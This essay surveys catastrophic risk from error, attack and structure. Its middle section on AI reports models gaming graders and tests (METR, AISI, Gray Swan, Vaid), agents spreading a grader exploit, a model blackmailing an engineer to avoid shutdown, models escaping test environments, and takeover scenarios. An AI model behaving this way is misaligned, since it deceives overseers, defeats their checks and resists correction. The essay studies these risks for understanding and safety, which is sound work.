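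Protection against attack can make mistakes more likely. A country keeps missiles ready to launch within minutes partly so that an enemy cannot destroy them first. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) argues that this readiness significantly raises the risk of a mistaken launch and adds almost nothing to security. Someone who fears a surprise attack more than a faulty sensor will disagree. In biology, a locked freezer helps against both carelessness and theft, but a general deciding how quickly missiles should be ready to launch may have to increase one danger to reduce the other.

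Some measures avoid much of this conflict. Barrett and colleagues considered a case in which both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each was confident that the other was doing so. Leaders would have longer to investigate an alarm, and the submarines could still reach their targets. In the model, keeping the submarines back in this way cut the median yearly chance of inadvertent war from 0.9% to 0.3%.

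## Artificial intelligence as the central case, 2008 to 2026

Artificial intelligence (AI) became the clearest modern form of the apprentice's problem, as Norbert Wiener had expected when computers could barely play checkers. People build an AI system to pursue whatever goal they give it. Like the broom in Goethe's ballad, and unlike germs or warheads, it can carry out an order in a way they didn't intend. It may also work faster than they can follow, and if it has a goal, it may have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

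### Yudkowsky's button

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California, wrote the chapter on AI in the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that few people would choose to destroy the world, so the possibility that somebody might destroy it by mistake is very worrying. Hardly anyone would push a button they knew would cause a global catastrophe, but people might push it if they were confident it did something else.

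Émile Torres's argument from error starts from the same idea, but Torres describes people pressing a doomsday button by accident, while Yudkowsky describes people pressing it on purpose because they are wrong about what it does. Handling the button more carefully would not prevent Yudkowsky's kind of mistake, and a single laboratory with a false theory could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Yudkowsky had in mind the false theory that a powerful AI would turn out friendly. He contrasted a civil engineer with an alchemist. An engineer who promises that a bridge will carry 30 tonnes chooses a design she can analyse and adds a safety margin. An alchemist who promised to turn lead into gold could not explain why his recipe should not turn gold into lead. Yudkowsky feared that AI researchers would combine working pieces of software without understanding the whole, and trust the result to be friendly.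 He thought ignorance was not deadly so long as the researchers knew they were ignorant. This part of the chapter has aged well, because companies now train large models on enormous amounts of data and cannot fully explain how the finished models work.

He divided the possible failures into two overlapping kinds. In a technical failure, the system does not do what its programmers think it does. One of his examples was a machine that learns to value human happiness from pictures of smiling people and then fills the universe with tiny smiling faces. In a philosophical failure, the machine works as intended, but its programmers chose the wrong goal. For example, idealists in the nineteenth century might have built a machine to bring about communism because they expected communism to make people happier. If they were wrong, the machine would have no reason to stop, because its goal was communism.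 If they had made happiness the goal instead, the machine might notice the mistake and try something else.

Yudkowsky also warned against assuming that an AI would do something just because it could. A superintelligent machine could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that doesn't mean the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. Likewise, a machine's ability to kill everyone doesn't mean that it would, so anyone who predicts such a disaster has to explain why the machine would want to cause it.

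### Bostrom on what a machine would want

Nick Bostrom tried to supply that explanation in *Superintelligence* (2014) with two claims about goals. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine could have making paperclips as its only goal. The second is that certain steps are useful for almost any goal. A machine with the paperclip goal will make fewer paperclips if somebody turns it off, changes its goal or denies it steel. It therefore has a reason to protect itself and acquire resources, even if it doesn't fear death or value power for its own sake.

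A modest goal, such as the apprentice asking for only one bathful of water, does not obviously solve the problem. Bostrom imagined a machine ordered to make exactly one million paperclips. It could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly, so it might go on building better instruments to check for ever. Its makers could tell it to settle for 95% certainty, but that would not rule out extreme ways of reaching that level.

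Bostrom's most troubling suggestion is that while a machine is weak, its best policy is to cooperate with people whether its goal is harmless or terrible, because they can still shut it down. Good behaviour in the laboratory would then reveal little about what the machine will do once it is strong. This has no counterpart in Goethe's poem, where the broom never pretends to be harmless.

A brilliant paperclip maker is possible, but these claims don't show that anyone's training methods would produce one. The theory is also hard to refute, because its supporters can always say that a well-behaved machine is waiting for a better time to act.

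### Russell's missing variables

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, made the argument more briefly in a 2014 discussion on the website Edge. He wrote that the danger was the ability to make very good decisions in pursuit of a goal that did not quite match human values. He dismissed the idea that a machine might spontaneously become conscious and evil.

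If people give a machine an objective that mentions only some of the variables that determine the state of the world, it will often push the others to extreme values, because doing so doesn't hurt the objective and may help it slightly. If people care about one of those other variables, they may hate the result. Russell called this the old story of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice or King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

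The simplest case has two variables and a fixed total. A town has 100 units of water a day to divide between its fields and its taps. People need both food and drinking water, so the value of a division is defined as the units for the fields multiplied by the units for the taps. At first the fields get 20 units and the taps 80. The town then installs a machine and tells it to get as much water as possible to the fields.

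| Water for fields (the machine's score) | Water for taps | Value to the town |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 95 | 5 | 475 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

For the first 30 units the machine is a great success, because the town had been giving its fields too little water. Anyone who judged the machine by these early results would want to give it more control. After that, every unit does more harm than good, although the machine's score keeps rising. By the end nobody has anything to drink, because the machine's instructions never mentioned drinking water.

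Russell wrote "often" because leaving something out of a machine's objective does harm only when the two compete for resources. If the town had unlimited water, the machine could soak the fields without reducing the supply to the taps. But a machine that used enough land, energy and materials would compete with nearly everything.

He wanted the field to aim for intelligence that is provably aligned with human values, rather than pure intelligence, much as nuclear fusion researchers treat containment as part of their job. He did not call for regulation of basic research, which he considered infeasible given how useful AI could be. In response to those who thought the problem too remote, he recalled that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933, a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

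### When leaving something out is certain to do harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned Russell's "often" into a theorem. In their model a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of them. They proved that the robot will eventually make the person worse off than any level you care to name, under these assumptions:

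1. The person always wants more of every attribute, and more of any attribute uses up limited resources.
2. The goal leaves out at least one attribute and never changes.
3. The robot keeps going until its score is as high as it can be, or as close to that as you like.
4. If you change the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or unacceptable.
5. At least one of the attributes left out can fall very low.

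The fourth assumption, the technical one, is that for any level of utility *u*, the possible worlds with utility of at least *u* form a bounded set. This holds, for example, if the attributes contribute separately to the person's utility and each additional unit of an attribute adds less utility than the last, relative to what it takes to provide.

The proof starts with the world where the robot's score is highest among all those the person would find acceptable. If the robot slightly reduces an attribute that its goal omits, and uses the freed resources to increase one that the goal includes, its score rises. Since no acceptable world has a higher score than the first, the new world must be unacceptable. A robot that keeps raising its score will therefore end up in worlds that the person would reject, whichever attributes the goal includes and whatever method the robot uses.

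Their worked example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, and their utility is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The highest possible utility is 20, with 5 of each. But well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. If the other two cannot fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the others, for a utility of about 14.1. In the simulation, utility rises, levels off and then falls below where it started, whichever two attributes the designers choose.

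The theorem describes what eventually happens, without specifying when. Real systems run out of money, and their owners replace them or change their instructions, so the second and third assumptions are the easiest to doubt. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell agree, and propose two remedies that each drop an assumption.

The first is to make the robot leave unchanged everything that isn't part of its goal. Any rise in its score is then a real gain. But getting the robot to avoid disturbing the many things that nobody has listed is nearly as hard as writing down the full goal.

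The second is to keep changing the goal. In the water example, the town would tell the machine to favour the fields until both uses had 50 units, and then stop it. This works in the model as long as the machine does not waste resources and does not change the world too much between checks. If it can waste resources without limit, the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately. The proof thus includes Wiener's point about speed as a condition. People can tolerate an incomplete goal if they can correct it faster than the machine can do damage.

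### Understanding a wish and acting on it

The obvious objection is that modern AI does not take orders literally. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, and one asked to plan a bath will not plan to flood the house. Richard Loosemore made an early form of this objection in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. We would think a person insane for proposing to make everyone happy by forcibly rewiring people's brains to enjoy sitting in bottles of dopamine. Loosemore asked why anybody would call a machine that proposed the same thing superintelligent.

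Bostrom answered that a machine could understand that its makers did not mean this. If its goal is the one they wrote down, what they meant matters to it only when it is useful for reaching that goal. People behave this way too, as when a student copies the answers from the back of the book despite knowing that the teacher wanted the class to work them out.

When Bostrom wrote, nobody could test this because no machine understood instructions well enough, but by 2025 several did. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes how models from several companies cheated on its programming and research tasks. "Reward hacking" means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the work. METR asked OpenAI's model o3 whether one such plan to cheat fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten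 times out of ten. Telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this. It also cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when METR presented that task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. People who did METR's tasks were paid more for better scores, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way.

This is good evidence that understanding a request does not guarantee acting on it, but not evidence of a plot. On some tasks o3 consistently described its actions as what the user wanted, and it may have treated other tasks as puzzles in which tricks were allowed. METR found the cheating easy to spot and fairly harmless in itself.

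The objection is still partly right. Unlike the apprentice with his broom, the makers of a language model can explain to it what a bath is for. The model's ability to understand what people mean is useful to them if they can train it to act on that understanding.

### How often models cheated in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of computer-security skills. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. But when the researchers asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time, and AISI acknowledges that some may have misunderstood the rules. So the cheating was probably a mixture of misunderstanding, which Loosemore thought a clever machine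 would avoid, and knowingly breaking the rules, which Bostrom predicted.

More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, and AISI attributes this to differences in training. Results published in December by the security company Gray Swan fit this explanation. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, while xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that cheating is not an unavoidable result of giving goals to clever machines.

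Even the best of these rates is not very low for a machine that works all day. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that agents meet such temptations many times a day in ordinary work, so the rate to aim for is very close to zero. The formula Torres used for doomsday buttons applies here too. An agent that meets 100 independent opportunities like the ones in the test has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once at the lowest rate, 0.8% (1 − 0.992^100), and about a 98% chance at 4.1%. Most of these cheats would be trivial, such as writing a program that passes its test without doing its job.

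METR warned that if developers punish a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Gray Swan's low figures could therefore reflect more honest models, better hidden cheating, or both.

### Cheating that spreads

Companies increasingly run agents in large teams, so the rate at which an agent cheats when working alone may be the wrong figure. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents' instructions forbade cheating, but the programming problems they had to solve included one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

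Among agents built on one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats in the team's record still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheat in each network, and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when honest agents kept quiet, but was 12% at the end when they posted warnings about the faulty test. Across all the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

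Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports a similar but unplanned episode at Google DeepMind. A hundred agents were working together on 71 open problems. They had solved 37 in about an hour when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. A method for exploiting the flaw spread through the agents' shared library, and within 27 minutes they had used it to get the other 34 problems falsely marked as solved.

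Torres's arithmetic and the 55% above both assume that mistakes are independent, and these results undermine that assumption. They also complicate the idea that machines will be safe once they can infer what people want. Agents in Vaid's experiments who copied a cheat often said they did so because the earlier one had been accepted. They had a written rule against cheating and a record suggesting that nobody enforced it, and many of them followed the record.

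These results may not generalize far. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. So cheating does not always spread, though another study Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more readily than an OpenAI model did.

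### Teaching a model the reasons

In 2025, Anthropic found that its models, like those of other companies, sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports what the company tried next.

The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the test. This cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained the values behind its choice, the rate dropped to about 3%. They then tried conversations in which the AI gives thoughtful advice to a user facing a dilemma. These are much less like the test, in which the AI itself has to act. Even so, they cut misbehaviour almost to zero, with about one twenty-eighth as much text as the best training on examples that resembled the test.

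In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants it to follow, along with stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. They suspect that the model had learned partly from science fiction how an AI behaves. If so, stories about disobedient machines may have made the model slightly more likely to disobey.

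Training directly on the test also made the remaining problems harder to detect, because it improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. This is Russell's missing variable again, except that here the company, rather than the machine, optimised the one thing it measured.

The evidence of 2025 and 2026 seems to me to support a middle position. Models have repeatedly broken rules they understood, so the optimists were wrong to think that understanding would be enough, but the pessimists have to explain why training has helped as much as it has. However, Anthropic's staff were testing their own company's older models on invented dilemmas, and nobody knows whether the same methods would work on a system that can recognise the tests and outthink the people who set them.

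### Is a takeover an accident?

If a misaligned AI system seized power and people permanently lost control, no person would have wanted this, including its makers. But unlike a virus that escapes from a freezer, the system would be acting with a purpose and might have planned for months. METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* already lists 44 much smaller cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions.

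People conventionally classify a catastrophe by whether whoever started it was trying to do harm. If the makers of an AI system started it by releasing the system, it was an accident. If the system started it with its first hostile move, the answer depends on what the system was trying to do. A machine that covers farmland with factories may starve people as a side effect, and its plan would work just as well if everyone survived. But if a machine disables the people who could switch it off, it does so because its plan would fail if they stayed in control. Arthur Samuel would have objected that a machine has no intentions except its programmer's. Whether or not we call it intention, the people trying to stop the machine need to know if it will look for a way round each obstacle they put up.

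It is more consistent to count an AI takeover as an unintended consequence, since the dispute over error and attack is about what people intend. This is awkward, though, because a misaligned AI could combine the frequency of accidents with the destructiveness of attacks. Ordinary, well-meaning companies, which far outnumber doomsday cults, could build one by mistake, and it could still be as hard to contain as a clever enemy.

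AI is the best case for the strong claim that unintended consequences are more dangerous than deliberate attack. Anyone who considers an AI takeover likely will probably accept the claim for that reason alone. But AI is also a rather odd case, because the usual protections against accidents, such as spare parts and safety margins, are designed for situations where nothing is trying to defeat them. Containing an AI that was trying to take over would require the methods people use against spies and saboteurs, while preventing one would require better engineering before anyone switches it on.

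### The dispute of autumn 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at the two companies, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", in posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

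Coxon thought Anthropic's work on safety was sincere, but he believed no company could responsibly build machines more capable than people while racing the others. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he suggested agreements between rival laboratories on the pace of development, or a temporary ban on certain advances. He denied that talk of extinction was a marketing stunt and said that senior people expressed more fear in private than in the press.

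Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the effort to make AI pursue what people want), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He put the chance that AI would kill everyone in the next decade at more than 10%. That is an expert's judgement, not a figure based on past cases, much like the estimates that participants gave in Oxford in 2008. It is notable mainly because Hubinger's job is to prevent that outcome and his employer would prefer a lower number.

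In July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. According to the Greek site Insider.gr's *Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους*, it said that industry, government and society might need the option of buying time to deal with new risks, and that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone. This is more cautious than a demand to stop. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* goes further, reporting that Amodei and other Anthropic executives had called on the industry to slow development. Sceptics can fairly ask why a company that believes this keeps building. Amodei's side can answer that if it stopped alone, less careful rivals would carry on.

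Critics object to the reasoning behind such warnings. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay from the AI company Mechanize, argues that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence and never offers a testable theory. Mechanize sells tools for automating work, so it has a commercial interest in the question, but the complaint is reasonable and also applies to the sorcerer's apprentice. A story can show how a disaster might happen without making it any more probable. The best response is to test the parts of the argument that can be tested, as the experiments on cheating do. Much of the most confident pessimism depends on Bostrom's claim that a dangerous machine would behave well until it was strong, which remains very hard to test.

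Other researchers worry more about what people will do with machines that obey them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that catastrophic misalignment was far more speculative than the other risks they considered, including misuse. They also doubted that training a model could prevent misuse, since a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it is for marketing or fraud. They proposed strengthening the defences that an attacker would meet later, such as email filters.

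*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers a more ambitious kind of misuse, the use of AI to seize power. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some refuse. A leader with enough capable and loyal machines could do without them. Better alignment would not help if it meant only that the machines did what their owner wanted. The apprentice could not stop his broom, but a perfectly obedient broom would be more dangerous if its owner wanted to cause a flood.

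## Risks that are neither accident nor attack, 2016 to 2026

People can also collectively cause a disaster that none of them wants, without anyone making a mistake. Each driver, general or company director involved may act sensibly, given what the others are doing. Such cases don't obviously fit Martin Rees's categories of error and terror, and over the past decade researchers have developed several classifications that include them.

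### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one by luck, and that inventions can't be undone.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

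1. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
2. Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together, especially when their own security is at stake.
3. People's motives vary. Many want money, power or comfort, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, which is 1.2 billion of today's eight billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could survive that, so the hypothesis could be true even if no technology ever threatened extinction. Bostrom says whether the hypothesis is true is an open question, but he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

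Nick Bostrom illustrates the vulnerable world hypothesis with four main thought experiments. In one, Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anybody can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. He wants other physicists to keep quiet, but to persuade them he has to explain why, which spreads the secret. Very few people would want to destroy a city, but one in ten million worldwide would be 800 people. The danger depends on how easy the weapon is to make and how much harm it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a germ that kills billions, a single success would be enough to cause a global catastrophe.

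Bostrom also imagines a world in which nuclear weapons are as hard to make as they really are, but striking first is safe. In the real Cold War, each superpower had missile submarines that the other could not find, so an attacker had to expect retaliation. In the imagined world, submarines are easy to track and launches are hard to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country loses 100 points if its rival strikes first, 10 if it strikes first itself, and nothing if neither does. Its leader does better by striking whenever the chance of an enemy strike is above 10%. The rival can make the same calculation, which makes an enemy strike more likely. With hidden submarines on both sides, a country that struck first would also lose 100 points, so even leaders who were no more peaceful would never do worse by waiting.

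In the example of worse global warming, the harm doesn't require a powerful actor. If the climate were several times as sensitive to carbon dioxide, the world might face warming of 15 or 20 °C instead of about 3 °C. Nobody could cause this alone, but billions of people would have ordinary reasons to contribute to it by driving cars and heating their homes.

A particle collider might turn the planet into a strange form of matter if its safety analysis had a hidden flaw, as the calculation for Castle Bravo did.

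This last case is closest to the sorcerer's apprentice, because people use a power for a good purpose and discover too late what it does. The warming case fits if we imagine a billion apprentices who each order one more bucket of water. A safe first strike hardly fits, since both leaders fully understand the weapon and fear each other. Someone who sets off an easy bomb wants the destruction, but Szilard, who cannot take back his discovery, is in much the same position as the apprentice.

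Bostrom also explains why a disaster at the first atomic test would not have been a clear case of bad luck. Suppose the scientists had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the question. They might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Nobody would have wanted the resulting catastrophe, but rivalry would have been as much a cause as miscalculation. Bostrom therefore counts a disaster as bad luck only if the people involved would have gone ahead even if they had been able to coordinate.

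The same test separates two kinds of unintended AI catastrophe. In the first, everyone wrongly believes a system is safe. In the second, a company has doubts about its system but releases it because a rival is about to release its own. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he complained about the race between companies, a problem that better engineering alone would not solve.

Bostrom thinks a complete halt to technology is unrealistic. He argues that two changes together could protect the world against most black balls. Policing would have to be good enough to catch anyone preparing mass destruction, and global governance would have to be strong enough to keep states from causing disaster through war or pollution. The policing might require constant surveillance of everyone. He presents this as one consideration among several and does not say governments should start now. The obvious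 objection is that such a system could become a worldwide tyranny that nobody can overthrow, which is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's own definition.

### What an obedient AI might discover

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls cheap, simple and immensely destructive technologies "recipes for ruin". The opposite view, which he names the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that people are extremely unlikely ever to find any. He thinks many technology enthusiasts assume this without arguing for it.

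If such recipes exist, building AI that obeys is not enough. Nielsen objects that proposals for provably safe AI work only if good people build the machines. He also expects superintelligent AI to uncover natural phenomena nobody now suspects. A perfectly obedient system could therefore give a recipe for ruin to someone who asked for one, or come across one while working on a harmless question. Switching off the machine afterwards would not help, because people would already have the knowledge.

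Nielsen gives some reasons to take the possibility seriously. The energy in a one-kiloton nuclear explosion would cost only about $50,000 if you bought it as electricity, so bombs are expensive because of the materials and engineering, not the energy. He also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium dust, each grain with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out ordinary ones. But magnesium burns in carbon dioxide, so once they knew enough chemistry to start a fire, it might spread across the planet. (He has made only basic checks of the chemistry.)

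Nielsen argues that ruin could be easy to cause even though it has never happened by chance, because chance produces new arrangements of matter very slowly. Water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that only a tiny fraction of the arrangements have occurred on Earth in billions of years, but somebody who understood water could go straight to a dangerous one.

But an obedient AI could search for defences too. The argument must therefore also assume that some recipes have no affordable defence, or that the defence would arrive too late. Nielsen concedes that no ordinary test could settle whether the world is vulnerable, because the question covers every technology people might ever invent.

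### Accident, misuse and structure

In the same year as Bostrom's paper, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that people who sort AI risks into accidents and misuse look only at the last step before the harm. They see a malicious user or a faulty system, and try to stop the user or repair the system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third category, structure, meaning the incentives and surroundings in which people make choices.

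One example comes from the First World War. European armies relied on railways with interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent account, this helped turn a crisis into a general war, although the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

We can tell whether a risk is structural by asking what would happen if one person behaved differently. A more careful technician might prevent a laboratory leak, but if one general in 1914 had been more patient, the timetables would still have put pressure on everybody else. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

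AI can make war more likely even if no AI system does any of the fighting. Bostrom's technology for tracking submarines was hypothetical, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that some analysts think AI might help to track them. A government that feared for its submarines might escalate early in a crisis.

Competition can also make AI itself less safe. One of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who might cut the project.

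The Uber case shows the scheme's weakness as well as its usefulness. The crash was an accident, but it also had structural causes, and someone decided to turn off the brake. *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, addresses this problem. One commenter summarizes the original post as arguing that much of the existential risk from AI may come from negligence, which falls between accident and misuse. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replies that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or company was at fault. A company that wants to avoid blame might therefore prefer to call a crash structural.

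Incentives influence almost everything people do, including terrorism, so nearly every risk could count as structural. It seems better to use accident, misuse and structure as ways to look for remedies than as separate categories of disaster. For example, Uber could have kept emergency braking on, and a regulator could have required every company to do the same so that none would be at a disadvantage.

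### Six ways for a catastrophe to begin

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who divide the path to extinction into a start, a spread and a final phase, give structural causes a more definite place in their classification. They sort human-made catastrophes by how many people it takes to start one and by what those people know and want. They draw the line between few and many at roughly 100,000 to a million people.

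| | Nobody foresees the harm | People foresee it but do not want it | People intend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few people** | Unseen: a new physics experiment goes wrong | Accident: an engineered germ escapes | Malicious: terrorists release a germ |
| **Many people** | Latent: burning coal before anyone knew it warmed the planet | Commons: burning coal now | Conflict: a world war |

Rees's error and terror fit in the top row, because he was thinking mainly of individuals and small groups. The bottom row holds the cases he left out. A risk in that row can change type. Chlorofluorocarbons were a latent risk until Molina and Rowland published their warning in 1974, and a commons risk afterwards.

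The next part of the scheme classifies risks by how the damage grows. An asteroid does enormous harm at once. A nuclear war grows through leverage, since a few people can set off a huge arsenal. A disease cascades from person to person, which usually gives people more chances to stop it.

The last question is how the catastrophe reaches everybody. It might strike everywhere at once, like a deadly burst of radiation from space, or travel with people, as a germ does. It might ruin the climate or destroy some ability that people need for long-term survival. Or somebody might hunt down the survivors, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call an agency risk. Intent therefore matters in how a catastrophe spreads as well as in how it starts, because an attacker could seek out people on an isolated island that an escaped germ might miss by luck.

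Their example of an AI catastrophe is a system that unexpectedly learns very fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. They class it as unseen at the start and as an agency risk at the end. This avoids the argument over whether an AI takeover is an accident or an attack, because it can start like an accident and end like an attack.

The chance of extinction from a given risk is the product of three probabilities:

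p = c × g × e

Suppose a catastrophe has a 50% chance of starting, a 10% chance of becoming global if it starts, and a 1% chance of killing everybody if it becomes global. The chance of extinction is then 0.05%. Cutting the 1% by half a percentage point would halve the chance of extinction, while cutting the 50% by half a point would reduce it by only a hundredth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which of the three probabilities is easiest to halve, and spreading a large budget across all three because the cheap improvements to each soon run out.

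Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* applies the same three layers to AI. People can try to avoid deploying a dangerous system, stop it from gaining power widely, and make sure humanity could survive if it did. The last two layers may be much harder to strengthen against a system that searches for ways around them than against a virus, which would make prevention more valuable.

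### From hazards to vulnerability

Some events would never end humanity by themselves but make other disasters worse. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention the deadliest accident in aviation, in which two aircraft collided on a runway. The airport was crowded with planes diverted after a terrorist attack at another airport, and the congestion kept aircraft from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. The attack, the congestion and a mistake all contributed, so it makes little sense to single out one as the real cause.

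Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, which they first presented at a Cambridge conference in 2016, make such interactions their main subject. They borrow a formula from the study of natural disasters:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

An earthquake is a hazard. It becomes a disaster when there are buildings in the earthquake zone (exposure) that are too weak to withstand it (vulnerability). Liu and colleagues think researchers have concentrated on spectacular hazards, although history suggests that civilisations often decline slowly and that a small shock can bring down one that is already weak.

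They sort vulnerabilities by how people come to have them. Some are part of being human, such as the need for food and air. Others result from omission, as when nobody builds a defence against asteroids, or from negligence, as when farmers all over the world plant the same few strains of staple crops, which one disease could destroy. Some vulnerabilities are deliberate. Governments keep missiles ready to launch on warning despite the danger of accidental war, and intelligence services conceal software flaws to use against rivals. In these cases people intend the weakness but not the catastrophe, so neither "accident" nor "attack" fully describes the risk.

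The approach is useful in practice because a store of food would help after a nuclear war, an eruption or a crop disease, whatever the cause. It has also reached the UN's disaster-risk office. According to *What could go wrong?*, a 2023 report for that office used vulnerability and exposure to identify hazards that might grow into global catastrophes.

But nobody has units for measuring these quantities across a whole civilisation, so the formula can serve as a reminder but can't be used for calculation. Liu and colleagues also list so many vulnerabilities, from computer chips to the ways people greet one another, that a government would struggle to know where to begin. They accept that their approach does little against the very largest hazards, since well-run institutions would not help if, for example, an experiment altered the laws of physics.

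### Harms that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, applies a similar idea to AI. She contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. The smaller harms include misinformation, loss of privacy, cyberattacks and economic disruption. Researchers usually treat these as ethical or social problems, separate from existential risk.

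Suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than 10. Misinformation makes people distrust official warnings, cyberattacks damage hospitals, and unemployment empties the treasury. If each lowers the limit by 2, the limit falls to 4. A shock of 5, which the society would once have survived easily, is now fatal, mostly because of the earlier damage.

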